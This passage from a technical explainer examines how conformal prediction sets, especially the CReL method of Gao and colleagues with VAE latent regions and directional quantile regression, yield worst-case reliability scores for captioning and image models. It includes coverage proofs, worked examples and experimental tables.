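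Together, the intervals form a box in the space of all images, which contains every image whose pixels all lie within their intervals. The box ignores how pixels depend on each other, which is a problem when using it for a worst-case score.

An invented model fills the whole picture with one random shade of grey, uniformly distributed between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The central 90% interval for every pixel runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Since all pixels share one shade, they are either all inside their intervals or all outside, so the box contains the model's picture exactly 90% of the time. The metric is 1 minus the difference in average brightness between the left and right halves, which makes it 1 for every picture from this model. But the box also contains a picture that the model can never produce, with a left half of 0.05 and a right half of 0.95. Its metric value is 0.1, so the worst-case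 score is 0.1.

The same thing happens with realistic prompts. If a model draws a black cat on a white wall, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the pixels in both places need intervals from nearly black to nearly white. The box then contains pictures with two cats, no cat, or random static where the cats should be. A search for the lowest CLIP-SIM would find one of these, or a pattern of small pixel changes that confuses the CLIP encoder. The result would still be a valid lower bound, but we would learn little about the model from it.

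Some pixel-wise guarantees do not give a valid floor. If a method guarantees only that 90% of the pixels lie within their intervals on average, nearly every picture may have some pixels outside. The two-line proof then does not apply, because it requires the whole output to be in the set.

### Intervals for semantic attributes

Intervals can also bound attributes instead of pixels. In some image generators, a decoder produces the picture from a point in a latent space, which has relatively few coordinates, and single coordinates correspond roughly to attributes such as a person's age or smile. The decoder turns most points in a box of attribute intervals into plausible pictures rather than random static.

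The box still doesn't account for dependence between attributes. If the target model draws only clean-shaven children and bearded men, the box also contains bearded five-year-olds. The decoder may well produce a convincing picture of one, although the target model never would.

Even without any dependence between attributes, the corners of the box are a problem. Take 50 independent standard normal attributes, as in the earlier Gaussian example. For the box to contain all 50 values 90% of the time, each interval must cover its own attribute with probability $0.9^{1/50}\approx 0.998$, so it runs from about −3.07 to 3.07. If the metric is a single attribute, the box gives a score of −3.07, which is better than the −7.95 from the ball. But if the metric is the sum of all attributes divided by $\sqrt{50}$, which is again a standard normal variable, the worst corner gives

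$$-3.07\times\sqrt{50}\approx -21.7 .$$

The highest lower bound that holds 90% of the time is −1.28 for both metrics. How conservative a box is therefore depends on whether the metric is aligned with one of its sides.

### Requirements for a worst-case set

| Set | What it covers | Guarantee | Meaning of its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Language Modeling | At least one acceptable text | Share 1 − α of prompts, for all but a share δ of calibration samples | Worst text that passed the filter, without a guarantee |
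| GPS | At least one acceptable text | Probability 1 − α on average over prompts | Floor for one more sample with probability k/(k + 1), whatever α is |
| Conf-Gen with the lowest rating | All selected outputs | Expected lowest rating of at least β | Quality after filtering |
| Pixel intervals | Individual pixel values | Limit on an expected loss | Often a picture that the model would not make |
| Attribute intervals | Individual attribute values | Depends on whether coverage is joint or per attribute | Plausible picture, possibly with an impossible combination |

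A useful reliability score needs a conformal set that covers the target model's own output as a whole and follows the distribution of those outputs closely enough to exclude combinations the model would not produce. An evaluator must also be able to find the worst member of the set. A list of sampled texts is easy to search but does not normally contain the next output. A box-shaped set can contain the next output, but it also includes combinations the model would not produce.

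Several methods aim to construct sets that fit better. CReL uses quantile regions in a latent space, other methods combine balls around samples, and *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) uses cluster-based density estimates. Conformal bounds on image-quality metrics do not require a set of images, so they avoid the problem of what shape the set should have.

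## Building a convex region in a latent space

CReL builds its prediction set as a simple convex shape in a latent space, then decodes it into outputs. Feldman, Bates and Romano introduced the idea in *Calibrated Multiple-Output Quantile Regression with Representation Learning* (2021) to build prediction sets for several numbers at once, such as a drug's effect and its side effects.

### From a V shape to a round cloud

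A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Feldman and colleagues show what goes wrong with convex sets using a synthetic output that forms a V in the plane. In one version, for the input $x=2$, the output is

$$\Big(\frac t2,\ \frac{1-\cos t}{2}\Big)\quad\text{with } t \text{ uniform between } -\pi \text{ and } \pi,$$

plus noise of at most 0.1. The left arm of the V ends near (−1.57, 1) and the right arm near (1.57, 1). A convex set that contains both ends must also contain the midpoint (0, 1), although real outputs with a first coordinate of 0 have a height of at most about 0.1. If the similarity metric is low in this gap, the gap determines the worst-case score.

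Their remedy has three steps.

1. Train an encoder that maps the outputs for each input to a standard Gaussian cloud, which is round.
2. Draw a convex region in that latent space, where a convex shape fits well.
3. Decode the region. The decoder is nonlinear, so it can bend a disc into a V.

In the example, a convex region drawn directly in the output space had more than three times the area of the decoded region at the same coverage. Feldman and colleagues also prove that the decoded region contains only possible outputs if the outputs have a continuous distribution for each input and the decoder reproduces that distribution exactly.

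### The autoencoder and its loss

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an output into $r$ numbers, its latent coordinates, and the decoder reconstructs the output from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder returns a narrow Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each coordinate $j$, instead of a single number. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the output from a random point drawn from these distributions, so nearby latent points decode to similar outputs.

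Training minimizes a reconstruction error plus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{r}\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big).$$

The KL term is zero when all means are 0 and all variances are 1. The two parts of the loss conflict, because if every output had the same cloud, the decoder could not tell the outputs apart. Feldman and colleagues found that a higher KL weight makes the latent points more Gaussian but the reconstructions worse, and they chose a weight of 0.01. Gao and colleagues use 0.001.

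Feldman and colleagues measure the reconstruction error as a squared distance. In CReL, the similarity metric takes its place:

$$\mathcal L=-\rho\big(\hat Y,\ \mathrm{Dec}(Z)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $Z$ is the random latent point for the output $\hat Y$. To derive this loss, Gao and colleagues treat $e^{\rho}$ as an unnormalized probability and ignore its normalizing constant. For a cosine between vectors of length 1, this is harmless, because the constant is the same for every reconstruction by symmetry. For other metrics it is an approximation.

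The purpose of the new loss is to make the autoencoder preserve what the metric measures. With the three cosine metrics, however, the change is small. For two vectors $a$ and $b$ of length 1,

$$\|a-b\|^2=2-2\cos(a,b),$$

so a smaller squared distance is the same thing as a higher cosine. Gao and colleagues scale their data to length 1 before training. The only remaining difference is that the cosine ignores the length of the reconstruction. The loss also rewards closeness to the original output in every direction equally, whereas the reliability score depends on the direction of the reference.

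The reconstructions are good but not exact. For BERT-SIM and the captioning model BLIP-large, Gao and colleagues report a loss of 0.0418 with 50 latent dimensions. Since this value is positive, the loss is presumably 1 minus the cosine, plus the small KL term. If so, the cosine between a caption's embedding and its reconstruction averages at least 0.958, which corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. GIT-large's average BERT-SIM of about 0.86 corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees between a generated caption and a human one. The reconstruction error is therefore not negligible compared to the differences the metric is meant to measure.

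### One latent space for all inputs

Feldman and colleagues used a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder also receive the input $x$. Gao and colleagues chose a plain VAE, which receives only the output. They trained both types on synthetic data, generated many outputs for one fixed input, and encoded and decoded them with each model. The plain VAE reproduced the spread of the outputs, but the conditional one collapsed them into a much smaller area.

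This probably happens because a decoder that knows $x$ can produce a typical output for $x$ and mostly ignore the latent point. The decoded set would then contain only typical outputs, and its minimum would be too high to be a valid lower bound, which would be dangerous for a reliability score.

The plain VAE avoids this collapse but weakens the original argument for a convex region. In an ideal conditional VAE, the outputs for each input form a round cloud. A plain VAE has one latent space for all inputs, and its KL term pulls the pooled outputs towards a Gaussian. Nothing in this loss makes the outputs for one photograph form a round cloud, so they could form a V or two separate clusters within the larger cloud.

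Each target model needs its own autoencoder, but training one takes little computation. Gao and colleagues trained one for captions in about 15 minutes on a single graphics card.

### Directional quantile regression

Once the outputs are encoded, CReL uses directional quantile regression (DQR) to build a region in the latent space. A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1, and the projection $u^\top z$ measures how far a latent point $z$ lies along it. For a given input, DQR estimates the α-quantile of this projection, which is the value that the projection falls below with probability α.

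To estimate a quantile, one minimizes the pinball loss, which penalizes errors on the two sides differently. For an actual value $y$ and a guess $q$, it is

$$\zeta_\alpha(y,q)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q)&\text{if } y>q,\\ (1-\alpha)(q-y)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose ten captions have these projections on some direction:

−2.0, −1.1, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 2.0

With α = 0.1, a guess of −1.5 has one value 0.5 below it, which adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the loss. The other nine values lie above it by a total of 15.5, which adds 0.1 × 15.5 = 1.55, so the loss is 2.00. A guess of 0 would give a loss of 4.30, and a guess of −3 would give 3.00. Every guess between −2.0 and −1.1 has one of the ten values below it and gives the minimum loss of 2.00. In general, raising the guess slightly increases the loss by 0.9 per unit for each value below and reduces it by 0.1 per unit for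 each value above. These changes balance when a tenth of the values lie below the guess.

In CReL, a neural network $f(x,u)$ predicts the quantile from the input and the direction together, so it can interpolate between inputs. Each direction then gives a half-space, which contains everything on the far side of the estimated quantile:

$$H_u(x)=\{z: u^\top z\ge f(x,u)\}.$$

The base region $R(x)$ is the intersection of the half-spaces for all directions, so it is convex. In the plane, this is like cutting off the outermost tenth of the cloud from every side with a straight line.

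A computation can use only finitely many directions, so Gao and colleagues draw a fixed list of 2,048 and use 1,024 of them in each training step.

### Why the region contains too few outputs

Each half-space contains 90% of the outputs, but different half-spaces exclude different outputs. Their intersection therefore contains less than 90%, even with perfect quantile estimates.

For a standard Gaussian, Feldman and colleagues calculate the shortfall exactly. The 10% quantile is −1.28 in every direction, so the region consists of all points with $u^\top z\ge -1.28$ for every $u$. This is the ball of radius 1.28 around the origin. The squared distance of a Gaussian point from the origin follows a chi-squared distribution with $r$ degrees of freedom, so the coverage is

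$$P\big(\chi^2_r\le 1.28^2\big).$$

In two dimensions this equals $1-e^{-1.28^2/2}\approx 0.56$. It falls rapidly as dimensions are added:

| Latent dimensions | Coverage of the base region at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.0016 |
| 50 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |

The synthetic experiments of Gao and colleagues have two latent dimensions. With a KL weight of 0.1, the base region contained 55.7% of the outputs, almost exactly the theoretical value. With their chosen weight of 0.001, it contained 44.7%. The close match at 0.1 is weak evidence that the autoencoder makes awkward shapes round, because the outputs for a fixed input already form a round cloud. Before scaling, they are a single point plus Gaussian noise of equal size in both coordinates.

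In the image and text experiments, the latent space has 50 dimensions. If the latent points were standard Gaussian, the base region would contain practically no outputs. The region uses 2,048 directions instead of all of them, which makes it a polyhedron somewhat larger than the ball, but by a rough calculation its coverage would still be below one in a billion.

CReL reaches 90% coverage by adding a margin of width γ around the base region. In the Gaussian case, the margin would have to extend the radius from 1.28 to 7.95, and the original ball would make up less than $10^{-39}$ of the new volume. The calibrated region would be the 50-dimensional ball that scored −7.95 in the earlier table, where the highest valid floor was −1.28. The shape that DQR learned would hardly matter, because a wide, uniform margin rounds off any small shape.

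Feldman and colleagues observed a similar effect when they applied DQR directly to four-dimensional outputs. The uncalibrated regions had such low coverage that they needed heavy calibration, which made them rounder and less adapted to the individual input. To limit this, they estimated more extreme quantiles, with 93% to 98% of the outputs on the inner side of each line. This helps in low dimensions. For Gaussian outputs in three dimensions, a level of 99.38% would give a region with 90% coverage. But in 50 dimensions, each half-space could exclude only about one output in $10^{15}$, and no dataset is large enough to estimate such a quantile.

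The latent dimension could be lower. Feldman and colleagues tried one to four dimensions on three real datasets, and a single dimension gave the smallest regions on two of them. Gao and colleagues chose 50 dimensions because the autoencoder's loss was low there, but 20 gave the same loss of 0.0418 and 10 raised it only to 0.0442. Even with 10, however, the coverage of a Gaussian base region would be 0.16%. For future work, Feldman and colleagues suggest skipping DQR and using a region designed for Gaussian data instead. With a nearly Gaussian latent distribution, a ball or an ellipsoid around a predicted centre would be simpler and probably work about as well.

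### When the base region is empty

If the half-spaces have no common point, the base region is empty, so no margin can be added around it. Whether this can happen depends on α and the number of dimensions.

Feldman and colleagues point out that DQR regions coincide with the regions of Tukey depth, a measure of how central a point is. The depth of a point is the smallest probability in any half-space that contains it, and the base region consists of all points with a depth of at least α. The centrepoint theorem, a classical result in geometry, states that every distribution in $r$ dimensions has a point with a depth of at least $1/(r+1)$. The base region is therefore certain to be non-empty if

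$$\alpha\le\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

In two dimensions the limit is 1/3, so α = 0.1 is safe. In 50 dimensions it is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the theorem gives no guarantee at the level that Gao and colleagues use.

A triangle in the plane shows how the region can become empty. Suppose the output is equally likely to be at each of the three corners. For any point in the triangle, some straight line through it has only one corner on one side, so no point has a depth above 1/3. With eleven equally likely outputs at the corners of the corresponding ten-dimensional shape, the maximum depth is 1/11, which is below 0.1. A captioning model that chooses equally among eleven very different captions could produce this pattern in a 50-dimensional latent space.

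For a Gaussian cloud, the centre has a depth of 1/2, and the region is not empty for any α up to that value. The region is therefore unlikely to be empty if the latent points for each input are close to Gaussian, but a plain VAE encourages this only for the pooled outputs. A network can also produce contradictory thresholds that no distribution would have. Gao and colleagues prove that the calibrated region is convex and compact, but they take for granted that the base region contains at least one point. An implementation should check this for each input.

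### Embeddings instead of captions and pictures

In the image and text experiments, the output that CReL encodes is an embedding of 768 numbers. The autoencoder compresses it to 50 numbers, then decodes those into another 768. It never processes words or pixels, and its decoder cannot produce captions or images.

Gao and colleagues state that their caption features come from BERT-base and their image features from CLIP. CLIP-SIM would need caption features from CLIP's text encoder, because the cosine between a BERT vector and a CLIP vector is meaningless.

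Using embeddings is a sensible shortcut for the score itself. All three metrics depend on an output only through its embedding, so a set that contains the actual caption's embedding still gives a valid lower bound. Working with embeddings also makes the method practical to run, since an autoencoder for vectors is much smaller than one for photographs.

However, the worst member of the set may not correspond to any caption or image. There are finitely many captions of limited length, so their embeddings are separate points. The calibrated latent region is convex and therefore connected, and a continuous decoder maps it to another connected set. If that set contains the embeddings of two different captions, it also contains a path between them, and most points on the path are not the embedding of any caption. For example, a set containing the embeddings of "A man playing the guitar" and "A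 man pointing a gun" would also contain vectors that match neither caption. Feldman and colleagues' theorem excludes impossible outputs, but it does not apply here because it assumes a continuous distribution.

The search can therefore find a lower metric value than any real caption in the set would have, which makes the floor more cautious but still valid. An evaluator also loses one advantage of using a set, the ability to look at the worst output. One example from Gao and colleagues shows a cat on a pile of books. BLIP-base, a smaller version of BLIP-large, writes "a cat sitting on a pile of books", which has a CLIP-SIM of 0.2698 and a worst-case score of 0.0097. The worst-case score belongs to a vector in the prediction set, and nobody knows what sort of bad caption, if any, that vector represents. An evaluator could look for the nearest embedding in a large collection of real captions,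 but that caption would have a different metric value.

### What the spread measures

The spread of CReL's region reflects both variation between runs and the predictor's errors. The data of Gao and colleagues cannot separate the two, because each model generated only one caption or one image for each of the 40,504 pairs used from MS-COCO, a public collection of photographs with human captions. A second caption from the same model for the same photograph would show how much the caption changes between runs.

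One output per input can be enough in principle. If similar photographs produce differently worded captions because of the random seed, quantile regression can pick up this variation by pooling them. To see how the predictor's errors add to it, let $h(x)$ be the information about the input that the quantile network actually uses. For any latent coordinate $Z$, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid h)=\underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid X)\mid h\big]}_{\text{variation between runs}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Z\mid X]\mid h\big)}_{\text{differences the network misses}}.$$

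The guitar and gun example illustrates the first term. The second term depends on the auxiliary network, and a better one would make it smaller without any change to the target model.

Captioning models often run deterministically. In greedy decoding, the model picks the most probable word at every step, so it produces the same caption every time. The first term is then zero, and the entire spread comes from the second. Any gap between the worst-case score and the ordinary metric value would measure how badly the auxiliary model predicts and reconstructs the caption.

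Gao and colleagues specify the image size and a maximum text length of 50 for the captioning models, but not whether the models sample their words or decode them greedily. For the text-to-image models, they report 50 refinement steps and a guidance scale of 7.0, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. Image generators start from random noise, so their output can vary between runs. But if an evaluator uses the same starting noise for every prompt, as is common for reproducibility, each image depends only on its prompt. Gao and colleagues do not describe how they chose the seeds for this noise.

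The second term is probably large because the quantile network is very small. It has three hidden layers of 8, 16 and 8 units, and Gao and colleagues trained it on about 6,100 examples. Feldman and colleagues used three hidden layers of 64 units in experiments with at most four latent dimensions.

The first layer has only eight units, which limits where the region can be placed. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the 768 input coordinates and the 50 coordinates of the direction. In an ordinary feedforward network, everything later depends only on these eight sums. The 50-dimensional latent space therefore has a subspace of at least 42 dimensions whose directions contribute nothing to any of the sums. The network must give the same threshold for a direction $u$ in this subspace and for its opposite $-u$, so the base region is centred on the origin in these dimensions, apart from irregularities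 due to the finite list of directions. The photograph can make the region wider or narrower there but cannot move it towards the expected caption.

How much this matters depends on how many latent dimensions carry useful information. The autoencoder's loss barely changes between 10 and 300 dimensions, so perhaps only a few do, and training may have devoted the eight sums to those. But the same eight sums must also carry everything the network uses about the photograph. The region for a photograph of a cat may well contain the embeddings of many captions about buses. The coverage guarantee would still hold, but the worst-case score would partly measure how poorly a caption for a different photograph fits this one.

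Comparisons between target models would also be less reliable. For a photograph of a man on a beach, BLIP-base writes "a man laying on the beach", while GIT-large adds that his arms are stretched out. Stock phrases are easier to predict from a photograph than specific details. Even if neither model's caption for a given photograph ever changes between runs, the model with the plainer captions may get the smaller prediction set.

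An evaluator could separate the two terms by running each target model twenty times on each of a few hundred inputs and encoding the outputs. The spread among the twenty latent points for one input estimates the variation between runs. If this spread is much smaller than the calibrated region, most of that region reflects the limits of the auxiliary networks.

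## Calibrating the region and testing its coverage

The base region usually contains far fewer than 90% of the target model's outputs, so CReL enlarges it by a distance γ. It finds γ with split conformal prediction, using the distance to the base region as the nonconformity score.

### How CReL finds the margin

The encoder turns the target model's output for calibration input $X_i$ into a latent point $Z_i$. Gao and colleagues then measure how far this point lies from the base region $R(X_i)$:

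$$E_i=\min_{a\in R(X_i)}\|a-Z_i\| .$$

The distance is zero if the point is inside the base region. Otherwise, finding the nearest point in the region means minimizing a squared distance under linear inequalities, because the region is an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. This is a quadratic programme, a standard problem that software solves quickly and reliably.

With $n$ calibration examples, γ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of these distances. The calibrated region for a new input $x$ contains every point within γ of the base region:

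$$S^{\gamma}(x)=\Big\{z:\min_{a\in R(x)}\|a-z\|\le\gamma\Big\}.$$

As an invented example in the plane, let the base region be the same for every input, a square whose sides run from −1 to 1. The latent point (0.5, −0.3) lies inside and has distance 0. The point (1.8, 0.2) is 0.8 from the right side, and the point (1.3, 1.4) is 0.5 from the nearest corner. Suppose nine calibration points give the distances

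0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.4.

For α = 0.2, the rule picks number ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so γ is 0.8. The calibrated region is a larger square with rounded corners. It contains (1.7, 0), which is 0.7 from the original square, but not (1.7, 1.7), which is 0.99 from its nearest corner.

For the captioning and image-generation experiments, Gao and colleagues set aside 5% of the MS-COCO pairs, about 2,025, for calibration. With α = 0.1, γ is the 1,824th smallest distance. Every input gets the same γ, so only the base region can adapt to the input.

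### Coverage of the latent points

The proof of latent coverage is the ranking argument from the example with nineteen photographs. Training fixes the target model, the encoder and the quantile network before calibration begins. Each distance then depends only on its own input and output, so if the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, their distances are too. The new latent point lies in the calibrated region exactly when its distance is at most γ. Therefore

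$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P\big(Z_{n+1}\in S^{\gamma}(X_{n+1})\big)\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper bound requires that no two distances are equal. With 2,025 calibration pairs, the coverage without ties is 1,824/2,026, or 90.03%.

Feldman and colleagues state the condition about ties in their version of the theorem, but Gao and colleagues omit it. Ties are common in CReL because every latent point inside its base region has a distance of exactly zero. These ties are harmless when γ is positive. But if the base regions contained 97% of the latent points, γ would be zero and the coverage would be 97%, above the stated limit of 90.05%.

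Gao and colleagues rule this case out for large calibration samples, because in more than one dimension an intersection of exact half-spaces contains less than 1 − α of the outputs. However, a network's estimated thresholds can be too loose. Feldman and colleagues therefore shrink base regions that cover too much by removing all points within a calibrated distance of the boundary. Without such a step, CReL's set would still be valid but larger than necessary.

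A signed distance would handle both cases. For a point inside the base region, it would be minus the distance to the nearest bounding plane. A negative γ would then move every plane inwards, and most of the ties would disappear.

The guarantee also requires calibration data that was not used in training. When Feldman and colleagues instead calibrated on the training data of six real datasets, the coverage of their method dropped from about 90% to between 87.7% and 88.5%. The coverage of DQR applied directly to the outputs fell as low as 75.6%.

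Gao and colleagues use separate portions of the data for the autoencoder, the quantile network, calibration and testing. They have no validation portion, and they do not specify which data they used to choose the autoencoder's best training epoch. Using the training portion would be harmless, but using the calibration portion would slightly violate the assumption.

### Coverage of the decoded outputs

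A latent guarantee is not enough for a reliability score, because ρ rates outputs. The prediction set $C(x)$ consists of everything the decoder produces from the calibrated region. Gao and colleagues prove that it contains the target model's output with probability at least 1 − α if encoding and decoding reproduce the distribution of outputs for every input:

$$\mathrm{Dec}(Z)\ \overset{d}{=}\ \hat Y\quad\text{given } X=x .$$

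The proof is short:

$$P\big(\hat Y\in C(X)\big)=P\big(\mathrm{Dec}(Z)\in C(X)\big)\ \ge\ P\big(Z\in S^\gamma(X)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The left equality uses the assumption. The middle inequality holds because every latent point inside the region decodes to a member of the set. A latent point outside the region may also decode to a member, so coverage can rise at this step. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the decoded set to be slightly conservative.

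In the image and text experiments, the assumption is almost certainly false. The decoder's layers are piecewise linear, so it maps the latent space onto finitely many flat pieces of at most 50 dimensions each. Together, these pieces have no volume in the 768-dimensional space. The embedding of a real caption would lie exactly on one of them only by coincidence, since training does not force the embeddings of new captions onto them. In the strict sense of the theorem, the decoded set probably contains close to 0% of the actual outputs, even if the latent region contains 90% of the latent points.

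This can invalidate the floor, as an invented example shows. Suppose each output is a pair of numbers $(t,s)$, where $t$ varies between −1 and 1 and $s$ is a small random error, equally likely to be positive or negative. An autoencoder with one latent dimension keeps $t$ and decodes it to $(t,0)$, which is very close to the original output. But if the metric is $s$, every member of the decoded set scores 0, so the worst-case score is 0. Half of all outputs fall below that floor, although it is meant to hold for 90% of them.

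Feldman and colleagues make a similar assumption about the autoencoder, but their coverage guarantee does not depend on it. They decode the base region first, then measure how far each actual output lies from the nearest decoded point and calibrate that distance. The resulting margin extends in every direction of the output space, so it compensates for errors in both the decoder and the quantile network. Gao and colleagues calibrate in the latent space instead, which is faster and gives them a convex region to search, but does not compensate for decoder errors.

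### A repair for the reconstruction error

One repair is to calibrate a second number, δ, that bounds the reconstruction error, and subtract it from the score. Neither group proposes this, but it uses only tools that CReL already has.

1. Split the miscoverage level into two parts, for example 0.05 for the latent region and 0.05 for the reconstruction.
2. Compute γ with α = 0.05. For 2,025 calibration pairs, this is the ⌈2,026 × 0.95⌉ = 1,925th smallest distance.
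3. Scale each calibration output's embedding and its reconstruction to length 1, then measure the distance between them. Let δ be the 1,925th smallest of these distances.
4. Find the minimum of the metric over the decoded region, and subtract δ.

To see why this works, let $a$ be the embedding of the new output, $a'$ its reconstruction and $b$ the reference, all of length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is their dot product, so

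$$|\cos(a,b)-\cos(a',b)|=|(a-a')\cdot b|\ \le\ \|a-a'\| .$$

With probability at least 0.95 the latent point lies in its region, and with probability at least 0.95 the reconstruction error is at most δ. Both therefore hold with probability at least 0.90. In that case the reconstruction belongs to the decoded set, so its metric value is at least the minimum $m$, and

$$\cos(a,b)\ \ge\ \cos(a',b)-\delta\ \ge\ m-\delta .$$

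This argument needs no assumption about the autoencoder's quality. A bad autoencoder would simply have a large δ.

The autoencoder's loss of 0.0418 for BERT-SIM and BLIP-large gives an idea of the correction's size. If this is 1 minus the cosine, the root-mean-square distance between an embedding and its reconstruction is

$$\sqrt{2\times 0.0418}\approx 0.29 .$$

The 95% quantile that step 3 requires would probably be higher. This is a large correction for a metric on which GIT-large averages 0.86. On CLIP-SIM, the correction could exceed a typical caption's score if the reconstructions there are about as accurate.

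That reading of the loss needs checking in the code. If 0.0418 is instead a squared distance between vectors of length 1, the root-mean-square distance is about 0.20. With a KL divergence of 10 and a weight of 0.001, the KL term would contribute 0.01 to the loss, and the estimate of 0.29 would fall to 0.25.

Subtracting the full distance is also more cautious than necessary, because only the part of the error that points along the reference changes the metric. If an error of length 0.29 pointed in a random direction in 768 dimensions, that part would typically be about 0.29/√768 ≈ 0.01. An evaluator who has references for the calibration data can exploit this by calibrating the drop in the metric itself. In step 3, the distance is then replaced by

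$$\cos(a',b)-\cos(a,b),$$

and the rest of the argument stays the same. This version works for any metric, not only cosines.

Real reconstruction errors may not be random, however. An autoencoder reproduces common outputs better than rare ones, so it might turn the embedding of "A man pointing a gun" into something closer to "A man playing the guitar". The drop in the metric would then be largest for the worst captions, which matter most for the score. Measuring this drop requires the calibration data.

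### Coverage and area on synthetic data

Gao and colleagues tested coverage on artificial data with two-dimensional outputs. Each input has 38 coordinates, drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 3.2. The output is a random linear combination of these coordinates and their squares, plus Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.3. They used 30,000 of the 50,000 samples for the autoencoder, 12,000 for the quantile network, 4,000 for calibration and 4,000 for testing.

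Gao and colleagues compared CReL with the method of Feldman and colleagues and with plain DQR, which has no conformal step. They made plain DQR's quantile levels more extreme until its coverage reached the target, which took levels of 0.01 for 90% coverage and 0.001 for 98%. The area in the table is the number of grid points, out of 20,000, that fall inside the region, averaged over inputs.

| α | Method | Latent coverage | Output coverage | Area |
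|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | CReL | 0.9770 | 0.9760 | 398.5 |
| 0.02 | Feldman and colleagues | – | 0.9718 | 377.8 |
| 0.02 | DQR | 0.9818 | 0.9872 | 749.1 |
| 0.10 | CReL | 0.8953 | 0.8915 | 232.7 |
| 0.10 | Feldman and colleagues | – | 0.8940 | 234.5 |
| 0.10 | DQR | 0.8823 | 0.9145 | 287.4 |

#### Are the shortfalls due to chance?

CReL's coverage is slightly below the target in all four cases. Two sources of chance affect these figures. The 4,000 calibration points determine γ, and another 4,000 points measure the resulting coverage. At α = 0.1, each source has a standard deviation of about

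$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{4000}}\approx 0.0047,$$

which gives 0.0067 for both together. The output coverage of 0.8915 is 0.0085 too low, or 1.3 standard deviations. At α = 0.02, the combined standard deviation is 0.0031, and the output coverage of 0.9760 is also 1.3 standard deviations too low. Shortfalls of this size are unremarkable. The one for Feldman and colleagues' method at α = 0.02 is larger, at 2.6 standard deviations, although their guarantee is the stronger one. The grid that approximates their region may be responsible.

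A single split of the data gives only weak evidence about coverage. Feldman and colleagues averaged their results over 20 random splits, and their method's coverage was between 89.8% and 90.2% on all nine synthetic and six real datasets. Gao and colleagues report one figure per setting for CReL, without a standard error.

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the mean absolute error as the metric instead of the squared error. The output coverage was 0.9735, 0.9540, 0.9405, 0.9147 and 0.8938 for targets of 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. Four of the five values are again slightly below target. If all these runs used the same split, one unlucky draw could explain most of the pattern.

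#### Outputs outside, latent points inside

The difference between latent and output coverage is harder to attribute to chance. According to the proof, decoding should leave coverage unchanged or raise it, but at α = 0.1 coverage fell from 0.8953 to 0.8915, a loss of about 15 of the 4,000 test points. Both figures presumably come from the same test points, so an unrepresentative sample would affect both.

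At least 15 outputs must have fallen outside the decoded set even though their latent points were inside the region. An exactly reconstructed output is in the decoded set whenever its latent point is in the region, so either these reconstructions were inexact or the approximation of the decoded set missed the outputs. A computer can decode only finitely many points, 20,000 in this case, so the approximation needs a rule for filling the gaps between them. Gao and colleagues do not describe the rule.

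A loss of 0.4 percentage points is negligible in practice. But the latent and output spaces in this test both have two dimensions, so the decoded region can have a positive area and contain actual outputs, and the thin-surface problem cannot occur. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the theorem's assumption holds when a decoder maps 50 dimensions to 768.

#### Comparing areas at equal coverage

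On their project page, Gao and colleagues describe CReL's regions as more informative than those of both other methods. The table supports this for DQR but not for Feldman and colleagues' method, whose regions have a slightly larger area at α = 0.1 but a smaller one at α = 0.02.

A fair comparison also has to account for the differences in coverage. For a round Gaussian cloud in the plane, the smallest region with coverage $c$ is a disc whose area is proportional to $-\ln(1-c)$. By this formula, CReL's higher coverage at α = 0.02 should make its region 4.5% larger than that of Feldman and colleagues' method, and it is actually 5.5% larger. At α = 0.1, CReL's region should be 1% smaller, and it is 0.8% smaller. The two methods are practically equally efficient here, which is still a good result for CReL because its calibration is much faster.

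At α = 0.1, DQR's region is 24% larger than CReL's, but its higher coverage would explain about 11%. At α = 0.02, it is 88% larger, of which coverage would explain about 17%. Extreme quantiles are hard to estimate, so the remaining difference at α = 0.02 is unsurprising.

All these regions may be much larger than the noise requires. By the formula for the data, each output coordinate typically has a standard deviation of about 18 across inputs, compared to 0.3 for the noise. If the grid covers the middle 98% of each coordinate, as in the experiments of Feldman and colleagues, and the scaling of the data preserves these proportions, an ideal 90% region would contain about 4 grid points, while CReL's contains 233. By this rough estimate, most of the region's area comes from errors of the auxiliary networks, even though the true relationship is a simple quadratic formula.

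#### Probabilistic conformal prediction

At α = 0.1, Gao and colleagues also tested probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP), which surrounds sampled outputs with balls. Its coverage was 0.9001, very close to the target, but its area was 854, compared with 233 for CReL. The PCP figures are averages over five runs with 1,000 samples per input.

PCP needs a model to draw these samples from, and Gao and colleagues used the default, a kernel mixture network that estimates the distribution of outputs from the data. The large area may therefore reflect a poor density estimate. An evaluator scoring a generative model does not need this estimate, because the target model can supply the samples. In the synthetic test, the formula could have supplied them. PCP would then have needed to cover little more than the noise, and its region might well have been smaller than CReL's.

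### How the autoencoder changes the coverage

Gao and colleagues varied the KL weight, which sets how strongly training pushes the latent points towards a Gaussian cloud. The latent coverage barely changed, but the output coverage and the area did:

| KL weight | Latent coverage | Output coverage | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8883 | 0.9945 | 1044.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.8995 | 0.9525 | 320.6 |
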